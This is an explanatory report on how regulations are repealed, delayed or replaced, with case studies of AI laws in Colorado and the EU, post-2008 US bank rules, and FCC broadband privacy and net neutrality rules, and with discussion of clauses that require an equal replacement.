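# How long AI safety rules last: repeal, delay, and clauses that require an equal replacement

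## How a safety rule can be undone

AI safety rules are legal requirements meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Some require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Others hold employers and banks responsible for the systems they use to sort job or loan applicants. Governments have written most of these rules since 2023, and some have already scaled them back or delayed them. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the first comprehensive state AI law in the US, and in July 2026 the European Union delayed the main duties in its AI Act, which applies across its 27 member states.

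A rollback is any act that reduces the protection a rule gives. One possible defense is an "equal-replacement clause" (a descriptive label, not an established legal term), which lets people remove or relax a rule only if they replace it with one of at least equal scope or protection. Similar provisions include the anti-backsliding provision in US law, a statutory ban on weakening an existing standard, and the non-regression clause in European law, a promise not to reduce existing protection. How much an equal-replacement clause can do depends on the kind of rule it protects, because different people can undo different kinds of rule.

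### The legal forms of a rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and the legislature can repeal it the same way. In the US Congress, that takes a majority in each house and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The process can be fast. On May 1, Colorado senators introduced the bill that replaced the state's AI Act, and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

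Repeal is harder to start in the EU because normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, including one that repeals another. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on the same text (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*). Agreement in the Council usually takes 55% of member states (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the population, and an abstention counts as a vote against (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). However, a law can empower the Commission to supplement or amend that law's non-essential parts on its own, through delegated acts.

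A legislature cannot prevent a later one from changing or repealing an ordinary statute. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the principle that one Congress cannot bind a later Congress, which can repeal or modify the earlier law or exempt a new law from it. The UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority* states the same principle for Britain. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Vermeule and Posner, 2002) says the U.S. Supreme Court treats the principle as an axiom, though constitutions themselves contain exceptions. An equal-replacement clause in an ordinary statute can therefore bind an agency, but a later legislature can repeal both the clause and the safety rule in the same bill.

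Agencies write much of the detail of US law in regulations, using power delegated by Congress. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the procedure. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments. It then answers the significant comments, publishes a final rule with its reasons, and generally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. To repeal the rule, it must go through the same steps again. If someone sues, the court reviews the repeal as closely as it would have reviewed the original rule. The agency must show that the statute permits the new policy and that there are good reasons for it, address earlier factual findings that weigh against it, and consider the people who relied on the old rule.

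The requirements for repealing a rule differ in some ways from those for making one. The 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that relieves a restriction, so a repeal can take effect on the day of publication. An agency can also generally withdraw a finished rule without asking for comments if the Federal Register has not yet printed it, and new presidents typically order agencies to do so soon after taking office. But an agency may have no authority to rescind a rule that a statute requires it to have, and this limit gives an anti-backsliding provision most of its force.

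Congress can cancel a regulation itself under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that lets it pass a disapproval resolution on a fast track by simple majorities. The resolution takes effect once the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*.

An executive order is a directive from the president, and it is the easiest binding form to undo. A later president can generally revoke one by issuing another, so the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls them potentially impermanent. The Congressional Research Service reports that the policy on what federal contractors had to tell their workers about unions changed direction in January or February of 1993, 2001 and 2009, each time soon after a new president took office. Congress can nullify an order that rests on power it delegated,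 but it cannot directly revoke one that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* notes that Congress has tried to withhold funding for such orders.

Guidance, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, is weaker still. It lacks the force of law, and the agency can usually rewrite or withdraw it without a comment period. Disapproval resolutions can also overturn some guidance, because the Congressional Review Act covers more kinds of rules than the ordinary comment requirements do.

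### The routes of rollback

Eight routes account for the cases that matter here. Several can hit the same rule, one after another.

- Outright repeal ends a rule and puts nothing in its place. In 2017 the US Department of Agriculture repealed a ten-month-old rule interpreting a law on the livestock trade and substituted no other interpretation.
- Repeal and replace means ending a rule and enacting another on the same subject in the same act. The operative words in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) are "repeal and reenact, with amendments".
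- A narrowing amendment keeps the rule but reduces what it covers or requires. With the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers tightened the definition of a "safety component", one of the tests for whether AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk. Software meant solely for convenience or user assistance, they explained, performs no safety function.
- Postponement moves the date on which a duty starts to apply and leaves its text in place. In the same regulation EU lawmakers moved the start of the duties for AI in listed sensitive uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.
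- Non-enforcement leaves both text and date alone while the responsible agency stops acting on the rule. Congress can force this by forbidding an agency to spend money on implementing it.
- Court invalidation happens when judges find a rule unlawful and strike it down, which ordinarily returns the law to its earlier state. A federal appeals court did this in January 2025 to the US net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic.
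- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. If Congress reserved the testing of advanced AI models to a federal agency, a California testing law would stay on the books without any force.
- Lapse under a sunset date needs no vote at all. Congress gave its 1994 ban on assault weapons a ten-year life, and the ban expired in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

Agencies have sometimes tried to delay a rule because formally repealing it takes a new round of rulemaking. Bowers and Sheffner report that US courts typically treat delaying a published rule as tantamount to amending or repealing it, so the agency has to ask for comments first. A separate provision lets an agency postpone a rule's start while a lawsuit is pending, if "justice so requires". Courts have rejected recent attempts to use it on rules already in effect, and on others where the agency could not justify the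 delay. These limits apply only to agencies. A legislature can change a date in its own statute by ordinary vote, without having to give a reason.

### What a replacement can keep or lose

An equal-replacement clause is meant to control repeal and replace, which is the hardest way of undoing a rule to judge because "equal" could refer to at least four things. Scope is the set of actors, systems and uses that a rule covers. Stringency is how much the rule demands of them. Enforcement is who can act on a breach, with what penalties and under what conditions. Continuity means that no period passes without a rule in force.

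Suppose a law covers twelve companies that train very large AI models. Each must hire an outside laboratory to test whether a new model helps people make biological weapons, and may not release the model until it passes. A new legislature repeals this law and, in the same bill, requires the same companies to publish a yearly account of whatever testing they chose to do on the same models. The regulator and the fines stay the same, and the new duty begins the day the old one ends, so the replacement matches the old law in scope, enforcement and continuity. Yet a company may now release a model that nobody has tested, as long as its yearly account is accurate. A clause that required only equal scope would allow this replacement.

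EU lawmakers made a similar but smaller change in July 2026. The AI Act had required companies that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended article still covers these companies, but it requires them only to "take measures to support" AI literacy and explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any specific level.

Colorado is a harder case because its new law removed the old law's most demanding duty but gave some companies new ones. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law covers only automated technology used for consequential decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or credit, while the old one covered all "high-risk" systems. The new law also drops the most demanding duty, which was to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI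 Law* (2026) reports that it replaces broad governance duties and impact assessments with disclosures to consumers, explanations after a bad outcome, a chance to correct data, and human review. But the legislature also ended exemptions for some federally regulated firms, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that small businesses using these systems are no longer exempt. A clause requiring equal protection would oblige somebody to weigh these losses and gains against each other, and it is not obvious how they would do so.

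Limits on enforcement can weaken a rule without changing what it requires. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must notify a company 60 days before suing it under the new law and let it fix the violation if a fix is possible. A company that expects this warning has less reason to comply before receiving it.

Continuity is the easiest of the four to check, but it guarantees the least. In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers repealed a 2015 definition of the waters that the Clean Water Act protects. They immediately restored the pre-2015 regulations, then adopted a new definition in April 2020. A definition was always in force, but its content changed twice in about six months. The EU faced a similar problem when it moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's main regime to a separate machinery law. To "avoid a legal gap", lawmakers told the Commission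 to write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. Whether a gap opens depends on whether the Commission meets that date.

The same EU regulation contains something close to an equal-replacement clause. For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties only where product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection" and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission applies this equivalence test, but the test does not bind the Parliament and Council, which can amend it whenever they agree to.

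### Measuring how long a rule lasts

The time until a rule is first weakened can reasonably be counted from two dates. Counting from enactment shows how long the political bargain held, while counting from the date the rule first applied shows how long anyone had its protection. The two figures can differ by years, because a law often exists well before anyone has to obey it. EASA's *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, a note from the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that a regulation has legal effect when it enters into force, but its requirements become mandatory only on the date of applicability.

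The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for AI in listed sensitive uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendment that postponed them took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before that deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties lasted about two years if counted from the act's entry into force, but they have no duration if counted from when they applied, because they never did. The act's literacy duty had applied for nearly eighteen months, since February 2025, when lawmakers softened it. Because one statute can yield several durations, it makes more sense to time each duty than the act as a whole.

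How long a rule lasted also depends on which event counts as its end. The Department of Agriculture published its livestock rule on December 20, 2016, delayed it on February 7, 2017, and again in April, and repealed it in October. The rule lasted ten months if measured to its repeal, but seven weeks if measured to the first delay.

Laws changed before they take effect need their own category, partly because the other ways of counting them are misleading. Recording such a law as having lasted zero days in operation makes it look as if it failed as soon as companies tried to comply. Leaving it out limits the average to laws that lasted long enough to take effect, which makes rules in general look more durable than they are. Colorado's AI Act belongs in this category, as the title of the National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) indicates.

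The politics of rolling back a rule also depend on whether it has taken effect. Before a duty applies, nobody has evidence of what it costs in practice or what harm it prevents, so both sides argue from forecasts. Companies that have not yet spent money on compliance also have no investment to protect. Once a rule has run for five years, there is evidence of its effects and companies have spent money to comply, so the two kinds of rollback may well have different causes.

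The full lifespan of a rule that is still intact is unknown. A law enacted in December 2025 and unchanged in December 2026 has lasted at least a year. A researcher can record that year as a minimum, but not as the law's lifespan.

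## US bank regulation after the 2008 crisis

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The House approved the final text by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39, and President Obama signed it on July 21, 2010. The act told regulators to supervise large banks more strictly and to bring most derivatives trading under regulation. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. Dodd-Frank provides sixteen years of evidence about how long rules last, compared with about three years for AI law. One of its sections, the Collins Amendment, closely resembles a clause that requires an equal replacement.

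Congress and the regulators have cut individual provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act without repealing the whole act. The most ambitious attempt at repeal, the Financial CHOICE Act, passed the House by 233 to 186 in June 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

### The swaps push-out rule

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate, a share price or a borrower's default. Before the crisis, large banks dealt in swaps through the same companies that held insured deposits. Section 716 of Dodd-Frank denied federal help, including emergency loans from the central bank, to most swap dealers. A bank could still use swaps to hedge its own risks and deal in swaps on interest rates and currencies. But it had to move ("push out") most swaps on shares and on commodities such as oil, along with some on defaults, into a separate affiliate with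 its own capital.

The duty was due to start in July 2013. Regulators gave the largest dealers two more years, and those dealers never had to comply in full. In December 2014 Congress needed to pass a spending bill to keep the government open, and section 630 of that bill let banks keep nearly all the swaps in question. After that, the duty covered only certain swaps tied to asset-backed securities. The bill passed the House by 219 to 206 and the Senate by 56 to 40, and Obama signed it on December 16, seven months before the extended deadline.

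The House had already approved nearly the same language as a separate bill in October 2013, by 292 to 122, but the Senate had not taken it up. The New York Times reported that year that recommendations from Citigroup, one of the largest swap dealers, appeared in more than 70 of that bill's 85 lines. With the language attached to a spending bill, senators who wanted to save the push-out rule had to risk a government shutdown.

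### The $50 billion threshold

Section 165 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, ready cash, plans for an orderly bankruptcy, and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. Congress did not index the $50 billion threshold to inflation or growth.

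In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter regulation to $250 billion through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The Senate passed the bill by 67 to 31 on March 14, the House passed it by 258 to 159 on May 22, and President Trump signed it on May 24. Companies with less than $100 billion in assets left the stricter regime immediately. Those with between $100 billion and $250 billion were due to follow eighteen months later, but Congress let the Fed keep standards for them where the Fed saw a risk.

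The Fed used that discretion in its "tailoring" rules, which its board approved by 4 to 1 in October 2019, with Governor Lael Brainard dissenting. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026) summarizes the four categories that resulted:

- Category I holds the global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. There are eight in the US.
- Category II starts at $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity.
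- Category III starts at $250 billion, or $75 billion in certain riskier kinds of business or funding.
- Category IV holds the other banks with at least $100 billion.

Category IV banks faced the lightest requirements. The Fed stress-tested them every two years instead of annually, and most no longer had to meet its standard requirement to hold enough liquid assets to cover a 30-day run. Congress had permitted these reductions, but the Fed decided how large they would be.

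### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, to more than $200 billion in assets, as technology companies deposited more money. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review that appeared on April 28. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* gives four conclusions. The first is that SVB's board and managers were at fault, and the next two are that supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses and then did too little about the ones they found. The fourth, the only one about the rollback, is that the tailoring rules and a change in supervisory policy "impeded effective supervision" by lowering standards, adding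 complexity and making supervisors less assertive.

Barr's team also estimated that under the earlier liquidity requirement, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short by February 2023. Under the new rules, its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024. The team wrote that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

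Others blame the failure almost entirely on managers and supervisors. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor and now Barr's successor, argued in 2023 that supervisors had the powers they needed and failed to use them. She also objected that a single board member had overseen the review. Much of the review supports her view of the failure. It calls the case (Zahn 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed'*) "a textbook case of mismanagement" and counts 31 open supervisory warnings when the bank failed, about three times the average at similar banks. An earlier stress test might also have missed the problem, because the Fed's 2021 and 2022 scenarios assumed low or falling interest rates.

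The two explanations partly overlap. Fed staff told the reviewers that after the policy shift they felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. If so, part of the supervisory failure was itself a rollback. It changed no published rule, so a clause about repealing and replacing rules probably could not have covered it.

### The Collins Amendment

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Regulators weight each asset by its risk and require capital equal to at least a set percentage of the weighted total. Before Dodd-Frank, regulators had begun to let the largest banks estimate some of these risks with their own models, which tend to produce lower requirements. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, thought it made no sense for the biggest banks to face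 weaker standards than small ones. The Senate adopted her amendment, now section 171 of the act, by unanimous consent.

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* directs regulators to set minimum capital requirements for banks and their holding companies, subject to two floors. First, the minimums "shall not be less than the generally applicable" requirements, which are those that regulators set for insured banks regardless of size. Second, they may not be "quantitatively lower" than the generally applicable requirements in effect on July 21, 2010. The law applies both floors separately to risk-weighted capital requirements and to leverage requirements, which compare capital with total assets and ignore risk.

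The definitions limit regulators more than the floors alone suggest, because they cover the required percentage, what counts as capital, and how regulators add up the assets. Suppose a bank holds $100 million in mortgages and must have capital equal to 8% of its weighted assets. If the mortgages have a weight of 50%, the bank needs $4 million of capital for them. If regulators cut the weight to 25%, the bank needs only $2 million, and a clause that froze only the 8% would not prevent this reduction.

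But the floors leave two gaps. If regulators lower the requirement for every bank, the parity floor falls with it. The 2010 floor does not move, but it preserves the standards of a system that had just failed. Regulators later raised one of the main minimums from 4% to 6% and added buffers on top, and the 2010 floor does not protect those increases. An AI law that froze protections at the level in force when it was enacted would also leave any later increases unprotected.

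#### How it constrained regulators

In 2011 regulators turned the parity floor into a double calculation, known as the dual stack. The largest banks had to work out their capital position once with the advanced approach, which relied on their own models, and once with the standardized approach that applied to other banks. Whichever result was worse for the bank counted. Within five years the standardized calculation was the binding limit for most large banks, according to Risk.net's *Has the Collins Amendment reached its endgame?*

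In a letter to the regulators, Jeremy Kress (2026), a banking-law scholar, and his co-signers collected other instances of section 171 limiting what regulators could do. In April 2020, during the pandemic, Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked Congress to modify section 171 so that the Fed could relax a leverage requirement. Fed chair Jerome Powell explained that July that an exemption would let banks grow their balance sheets. Congress did not grant one. In 2025 the agencies loosened a separate leverage rule for the largest banks but left the basic leverage requirement unchanged, having noted in their proposal that changing it would implicate section 171. These cases are the best evidence that the clause works, since officials who wanted more flexibility said publicly that the law prevented it.

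#### How Congress amended it

Congress can change section 171 and has done so repeatedly. President Obama signed the first two amendments on December 18, 2014. One widened an exemption for small bank holding companies. The other let the Fed leave state-regulated insurance businesses out of the capital calculations for insurers that own banks, because the Fed had repeatedly suggested that it lacked authority to treat those insurers differently. Collins sponsored that change herself. A year later, Congress changed the date of a size test so that more institutions could avoid certain deductions from their capital.

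The 2018 act went further by widening the small-company exemption again and telling regulators to create a simple capital ratio of between 8% and 10% for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. A qualifying bank that exceeds the ratio "shall be considered to have met" the generally applicable requirements. Congress thus declared the old and new standards equivalent. That may be sensible for small banks, but it shows that a legislature can simply declare an equivalence test met when the test binds only its agencies.

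Still, Congress has never removed either floor for the largest banks. The core of the amendment has stayed in force for them through several changes of party control and at least one direct request from the Fed for relief.

#### The dispute of 2026

On March 19, 2026, the Fed and two other bank regulators proposed to abolish the dual stack. Banks in Categories I and II would use only a new "expanded risk-based approach". Other banks would use a revised standardized approach but could choose the expanded one instead. The Fed approved the proposals 6 to 1, with Barr dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026). The agencies estimated that the plan, together with changes to stress tests and to a surcharge on the biggest banks, would cut the core capital requirement of Category I and II companies by about 4.8%. For companies with less than $100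 billion in assets, they estimated that the revised standardized approach would cut it by between 7% and 8%.

Whether this breaks the parity floor depends on what "generally applicable" means. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers reason that if any bank may choose the expanded approach, both methods are generally applicable. The floor would then be the lower of the two, and a large bank using the expanded approach could not fall below it.

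Kress and his co-signers reject that reading. Regulators expect few small banks to take up the option, so the standardized approach would remain the rule for nearly all other banks. Using data from mid-2025, the agencies estimate that the largest banks' risk-weighted assets would total $7.768 trillion under the expanded approach alone, about 0.1% less than the $7.776 trillion total if the standardized approach still served as a floor. A lower total means less required capital. Regulators could close the gap with a small adjustment, but the letter's more important argument is that this fix would not last, because banks could then rearrange their holdings to suit the one remaining calculation.

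Kress and his co-signers also cite the 2010 floor in their letter. The proposals would give some mortgages a risk weight of 25%, while in 2010 no mortgage had a weight below 50%. But the statute does not specify whether to compare each kind of asset or the total, and other requirements have become stricter since 2010. The letter therefore claims only that the agencies have failed to show compliance. That complaint is hard to dismiss, since the proposals contain no analysis of section 171.

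Kress and his co-signers seem to have the better case on the plain meaning of the words. The opposing reading would let regulators escape the parity floor by offering every bank a method that only the largest would want. Still, legal experts who spoke to Risk.net for *Can US regulators keep Collins happy with one capital stack?* thought the proposals could comply, though perhaps only with a fuller explanation. A court would decide the question without deferring to the agencies, but the banks that the rules cover have no reason to sue, and anyone else would have to show that weaker rules for large banks had injured them.

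The regulators had not finished by December 1, 2026, when Bowman told a House committee that she expected final rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Fed is also working on a plan to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. Other parts of the capital rules lie largely outside section 171, whose floors apply to the legal minimum. The Fed's stress tests, for example, set a buffer above that minimum. Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Fed voted 6 to 1 on September 30 to change these tests and will now average their results over two years.

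In 2026, regulators also proposed tightening the rules by requiring Category III and IV banks to count most unrealized gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. Losses of this kind helped bring down SVB, and the existing rules had allowed the bank to leave them out.

### What lasted

Congress first cut the provisions below at very different ages.

| Provision | First cut by Congress | Age at that date | What remained |
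|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps push-out | December 2014 | 4 years 5 months | A rule for certain swaps on asset-backed securities |
| Collins Amendment | December 2014 | 4 years 5 months | Both floors for large banks |
| $50 billion threshold | May 2018 | 7 years 10 months | A $250 billion threshold, with Fed discretion from $100 billion |
| Volcker rule, a ban on banks trading for their own profit | May 2018 | 7 years 10 months | The ban, with an exemption for most banks under $10 billion |
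| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding | July 2025 | 14 years 11 months | The bureau, with its funding cap cut from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's operating expenses |

Lawmakers have largely kept the requirement that standard swaps pass through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and collect collateral from both. They have also kept the government's power to wind down a large financial firm that is failing. These two measures required new institutions or a rebuilt market, and firms that have already paid for such changes may have less to gain from undoing them.

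Rules that agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act were easier to overturn than the act itself. Section 1504 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to make oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. A court threw out the SEC's first rule in 2013. The agency issued another in 2016, and Congress canceled it with a disapproval resolution in February 2017. The act still required a rule, but a disapproval resolution bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form, so the law came close to forbidding an equal replacement. In December 2020 the SEC adopted a third rule, which required less detailed disclosure.

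The Glass-Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities, lasted far longer. Congress repealed the ban on common ownership of the two businesses in November 1999, after 66 years. The Fed had started to weaken the separation in 1987, when it let bank affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from otherwise forbidden securities business, and it had raised the limit to 25% by the end of 1996. Even so, the separation lasted more than half a century before that first major change. One likely reason is that it protected securities firms from competition by banks, so those firms had a motive to defend it. Few large banks had a similar motive to defend the swaps push-out.

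### Explanations: the sine curve and the regulatory cycle

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that oversight follows a "regulatory sine curve", intensifying after a crash and slackening as markets recover. In his account, angry voters make it worthwhile for politicians to defy the financial industry after a crash. Once the public loses interest, the industry still has a large stake in each rule and the staff to pursue it, while the people the rule protects are numerous and unorganized. Coffee drew mainly on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, and on the early fights over carrying out Dodd-Frank. Those cases are thin evidence for a general law of politics, but he published before the cuts of 2014 and 2018, and both fit what he expected.

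*Regulatory Cycles*, a 2018 International Monetary Fund working paper by Jihad Dagher, examined ten famous financial booms and busts since the 18th century. Governments tended to loosen rules or supervision during the booms and tighten them after the crashes, and the new rules did not always survive the next boom. Because Dagher chose episodes that ended in a crisis, his study cannot show how often governments loosen rules without a crisis following, or how often post-crisis rules survive. The pattern also has no fixed timing. Britain passed its Bubble Act in 1720, during a mania for company shares, and kept it until the boom of 1825.

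The more serious objection is that a falling curve looks the same whether lobbyists are weakening a good rule or lawmakers are correcting a bad one. Laws written in a crisis can easily contain mistakes, and the $50 billion threshold may have been one of them. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor in charge of bank supervision and not a supporter of deregulation, suggested raising it to $100 billion in 2014. Barney Frank, for whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, also came to think it was too low, though by 2015 he had joined the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB. In the Senate, 17 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the 2018 act. Many of them could reasonably have thought that an ordinary regional lender with $60 billion in assets did not need the same rules as the big Wall Street banks. However, Congress raised the threshold past $100 billion, and the Fed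 then used its discretion to loosen the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, a group that SVB soon joined.

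## US broadband privacy and net neutrality rules

Congress canceled a set of privacy rules for internet providers about five months after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, adopted them. It had taken more than four years to make its first cuts to the Dodd-Frank Act. The FCC also adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, which stopped providers from blocking, slowing or favoring traffic. It repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. The way each protection was removed determined who could bring it back.

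Both sets of rules depended on how the FCC classified broadband. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service", such as telephone calls, far more heavily than an "information service". In February 2015 it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, which let it impose net neutrality and apply a privacy section written for telephone companies. The change also ended the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer-protection agency, over broadband, because the FTC cannot regulate telecommunications carriers.

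### Five months of broadband privacy

The FCC adopted the privacy rules in October 2016 by 3 votes to 2. Providers would have to explain what data they collected, protect it, report breaches, and get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing history. Supporters pointed out that a provider can see much of what its customers do online, and that many households have few providers to choose from. The two dissenters, both Republicans, objected that websites collected similar data under the FTC's looser standards.

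The rules had staggered start dates, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FCC Stays Portion of Broadband Privacy Rules* (2017). The only one that ever took effect was a ban on refusing service to customers who would not waive their privacy rights, which began on January 3, 2017. The security requirements were due to follow on March 2, breach reporting in June at the earliest, and the consent rules in December at the earliest.

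President Trump took office that January and made Ajit Pai, one of the dissenters, the FCC's chairman. On March 1, a day before the security duties were due to start, the commission voted 2 to 1 to suspend them. The FCC's *Order Granting Stay Petition in Part* (2017) argued, among other reasons, that providers should not have to spend money on rules the commission would probably revise. As evidence, it cited the fact that most of the commissioners then in office had voted against the rules.

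In mid-March, lawyers at Faegre Drinker thought the suspension might make Congress less likely to intervene. A week later, the Senate voted 50 to 48 to cancel the entire privacy order, and the House followed on March 28 by a vote of 215 to 205 (LegiScan's *Votes*). Trump signed the resolution on April 3. The FCC then reinstated its older privacy rules for telephone companies.

Broadband customers got no replacement for the detailed privacy rules. The FTC could not police providers' broadband service until June 2018, when the FCC's reversal of the 2015 classification took effect. Until then, customers had only the general privacy duty in the Communications Act, with no detailed rules on how providers had to meet it.

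### How Congress cancels a rule

The Congressional Review Act sets out the procedure that Congress used:

1. The agency sends its finished rule to both houses with a short report.
2. A member introduces a disapproval resolution. The statute supplies the wording, and members fill in two blanks, one for the agency and one for the subject of the rule.
3. For roughly 60 days of session, the Senate can use a fast track. Thirty senators can force the resolution out of committee after 20 days, and debate lasts at most ten hours. Opponents cannot filibuster, which means holding up a bill until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that a simple majority is enough.
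4. The House passes the resolution by a simple majority, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.
5. The rule loses all force, even if companies are already following it, and the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form".

A look-back window extends this power to rules from late in the previous session. If an agency submits a rule during the last 60 working days of one session, Congress gets a new period to act in the next. Because Congress does not meet every day, those 60 days can span several months. In 2017 the window went back to mid-June 2016, so it covered the privacy rules but not the 2015 net neutrality rules.

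Presidents rarely sign resolutions that repeal their own administration's rules, and Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 resolutions that presidents vetoed. The act therefore works mainly when one party has just taken the White House and also controls both houses of Congress. A rule finished a year before an election is much safer from repeal under the act than the same rule finished a month before.

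Before 2017 Congress had used the act successfully only once. Trump signed 15 disapproval resolutions in 2017 and one in 2018, and President Biden signed three in 2021. In 2025 Trump signed 22, including several against energy standards for appliances, which brought the total since 1996 to 42, according to Ballotpedia (2025). The current Congress had passed only 121 laws by mid-October 2026 (DeSilver, *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, 2026), and nearly a fifth of them were disapproval resolutions.

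The time limit does not always protect older rules, because the clock may not start until an agency submits a rule. Agencies often leave plans and guidance unsubmitted because they do not consider them rules. In December 2025 Congress was able to cancel an April 2022 management plan for an Alaskan oil reserve because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had determined that the plan was a rule (The Regulatory Review, *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*, 2026). Congress could likewise cancel an AI agency's guidance years later if the agency never submitted it.

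### A ban on equal replacements

When Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency cannot reissue it unless a later law specifically authorizes the new rule. This is nearly the opposite of an equal-replacement clause, because it bars the most obvious equal replacement.

An agency could in theory satisfy the bar with a much stricter rule, but officials who have just lost a rule have good reason to propose a weaker one or none. The first rule that Congress canceled, in March 2001, required employers to reduce injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting. The Labor Department had spent about a decade preparing it and has never issued another general rule on the subject.

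The scope of the bar depends on the meaning of "substantially the same." Courts had hardly considered that phrase before December 2023, when the FCC voted 3 to 2 to make telephone companies report breaches of personal information such as Social Security numbers. The canceled privacy order had contained a similar requirement, and industry groups sued.

A Sixth Circuit panel upheld the new rule 2 to 1 in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025). Under the majority's test, a court first reads the disapproval resolution to identify the rule that Congress rejected, then compares that whole rule with the whole new one. The 2017 resolution named the entire privacy order, which covered consent, security and much else, while the new rule dealt only with data breaches. The majority therefore found that the order and the new rule were not substantially the same.

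The majority added that the new rule would still be valid even if a court compared only the two sets of breach duties. The FCC had extended the duties to phone relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, given companies more freedom to decide what to tell customers, and exempted employees who saw data in good faith and did not misuse it.

Judge Richard Griffin dissented. The statute defines a rule as "the whole or a part" of an agency's statement, so in his view Congress had rejected every part of the privacy order when it rejected the whole. He also thought the two sets of breach duties were nearly identical. Both covered personal information beyond telephone records and included accidental disclosures. Both required companies to notify the FCC, the FBI and the Secret Service, and to tell customers within 30 days. The earlier 2007 rule also required notice to customers,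 the FBI and the Secret Service, but it covered only telephone records and intentional breaches, did not require notice to the FCC, and set no deadline for telling customers.

Griffin's main worry was that an agency could evade a cancellation by reissuing the same rules in pieces. If Congress cancelled an order made up of rules A, B, C and D, the majority's test would let the agency reissue A and B in one order and C and D in another, because neither would count as substantially the same as the original. The majority replied that Congress could avoid this by writing narrower resolutions. But Michael Fragoso, a former Senate lawyer who helped draft the 2017 resolution, told the court that Senate rules did not allow such wording, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If he is right, the majority's answer to Griffin is much weaker.

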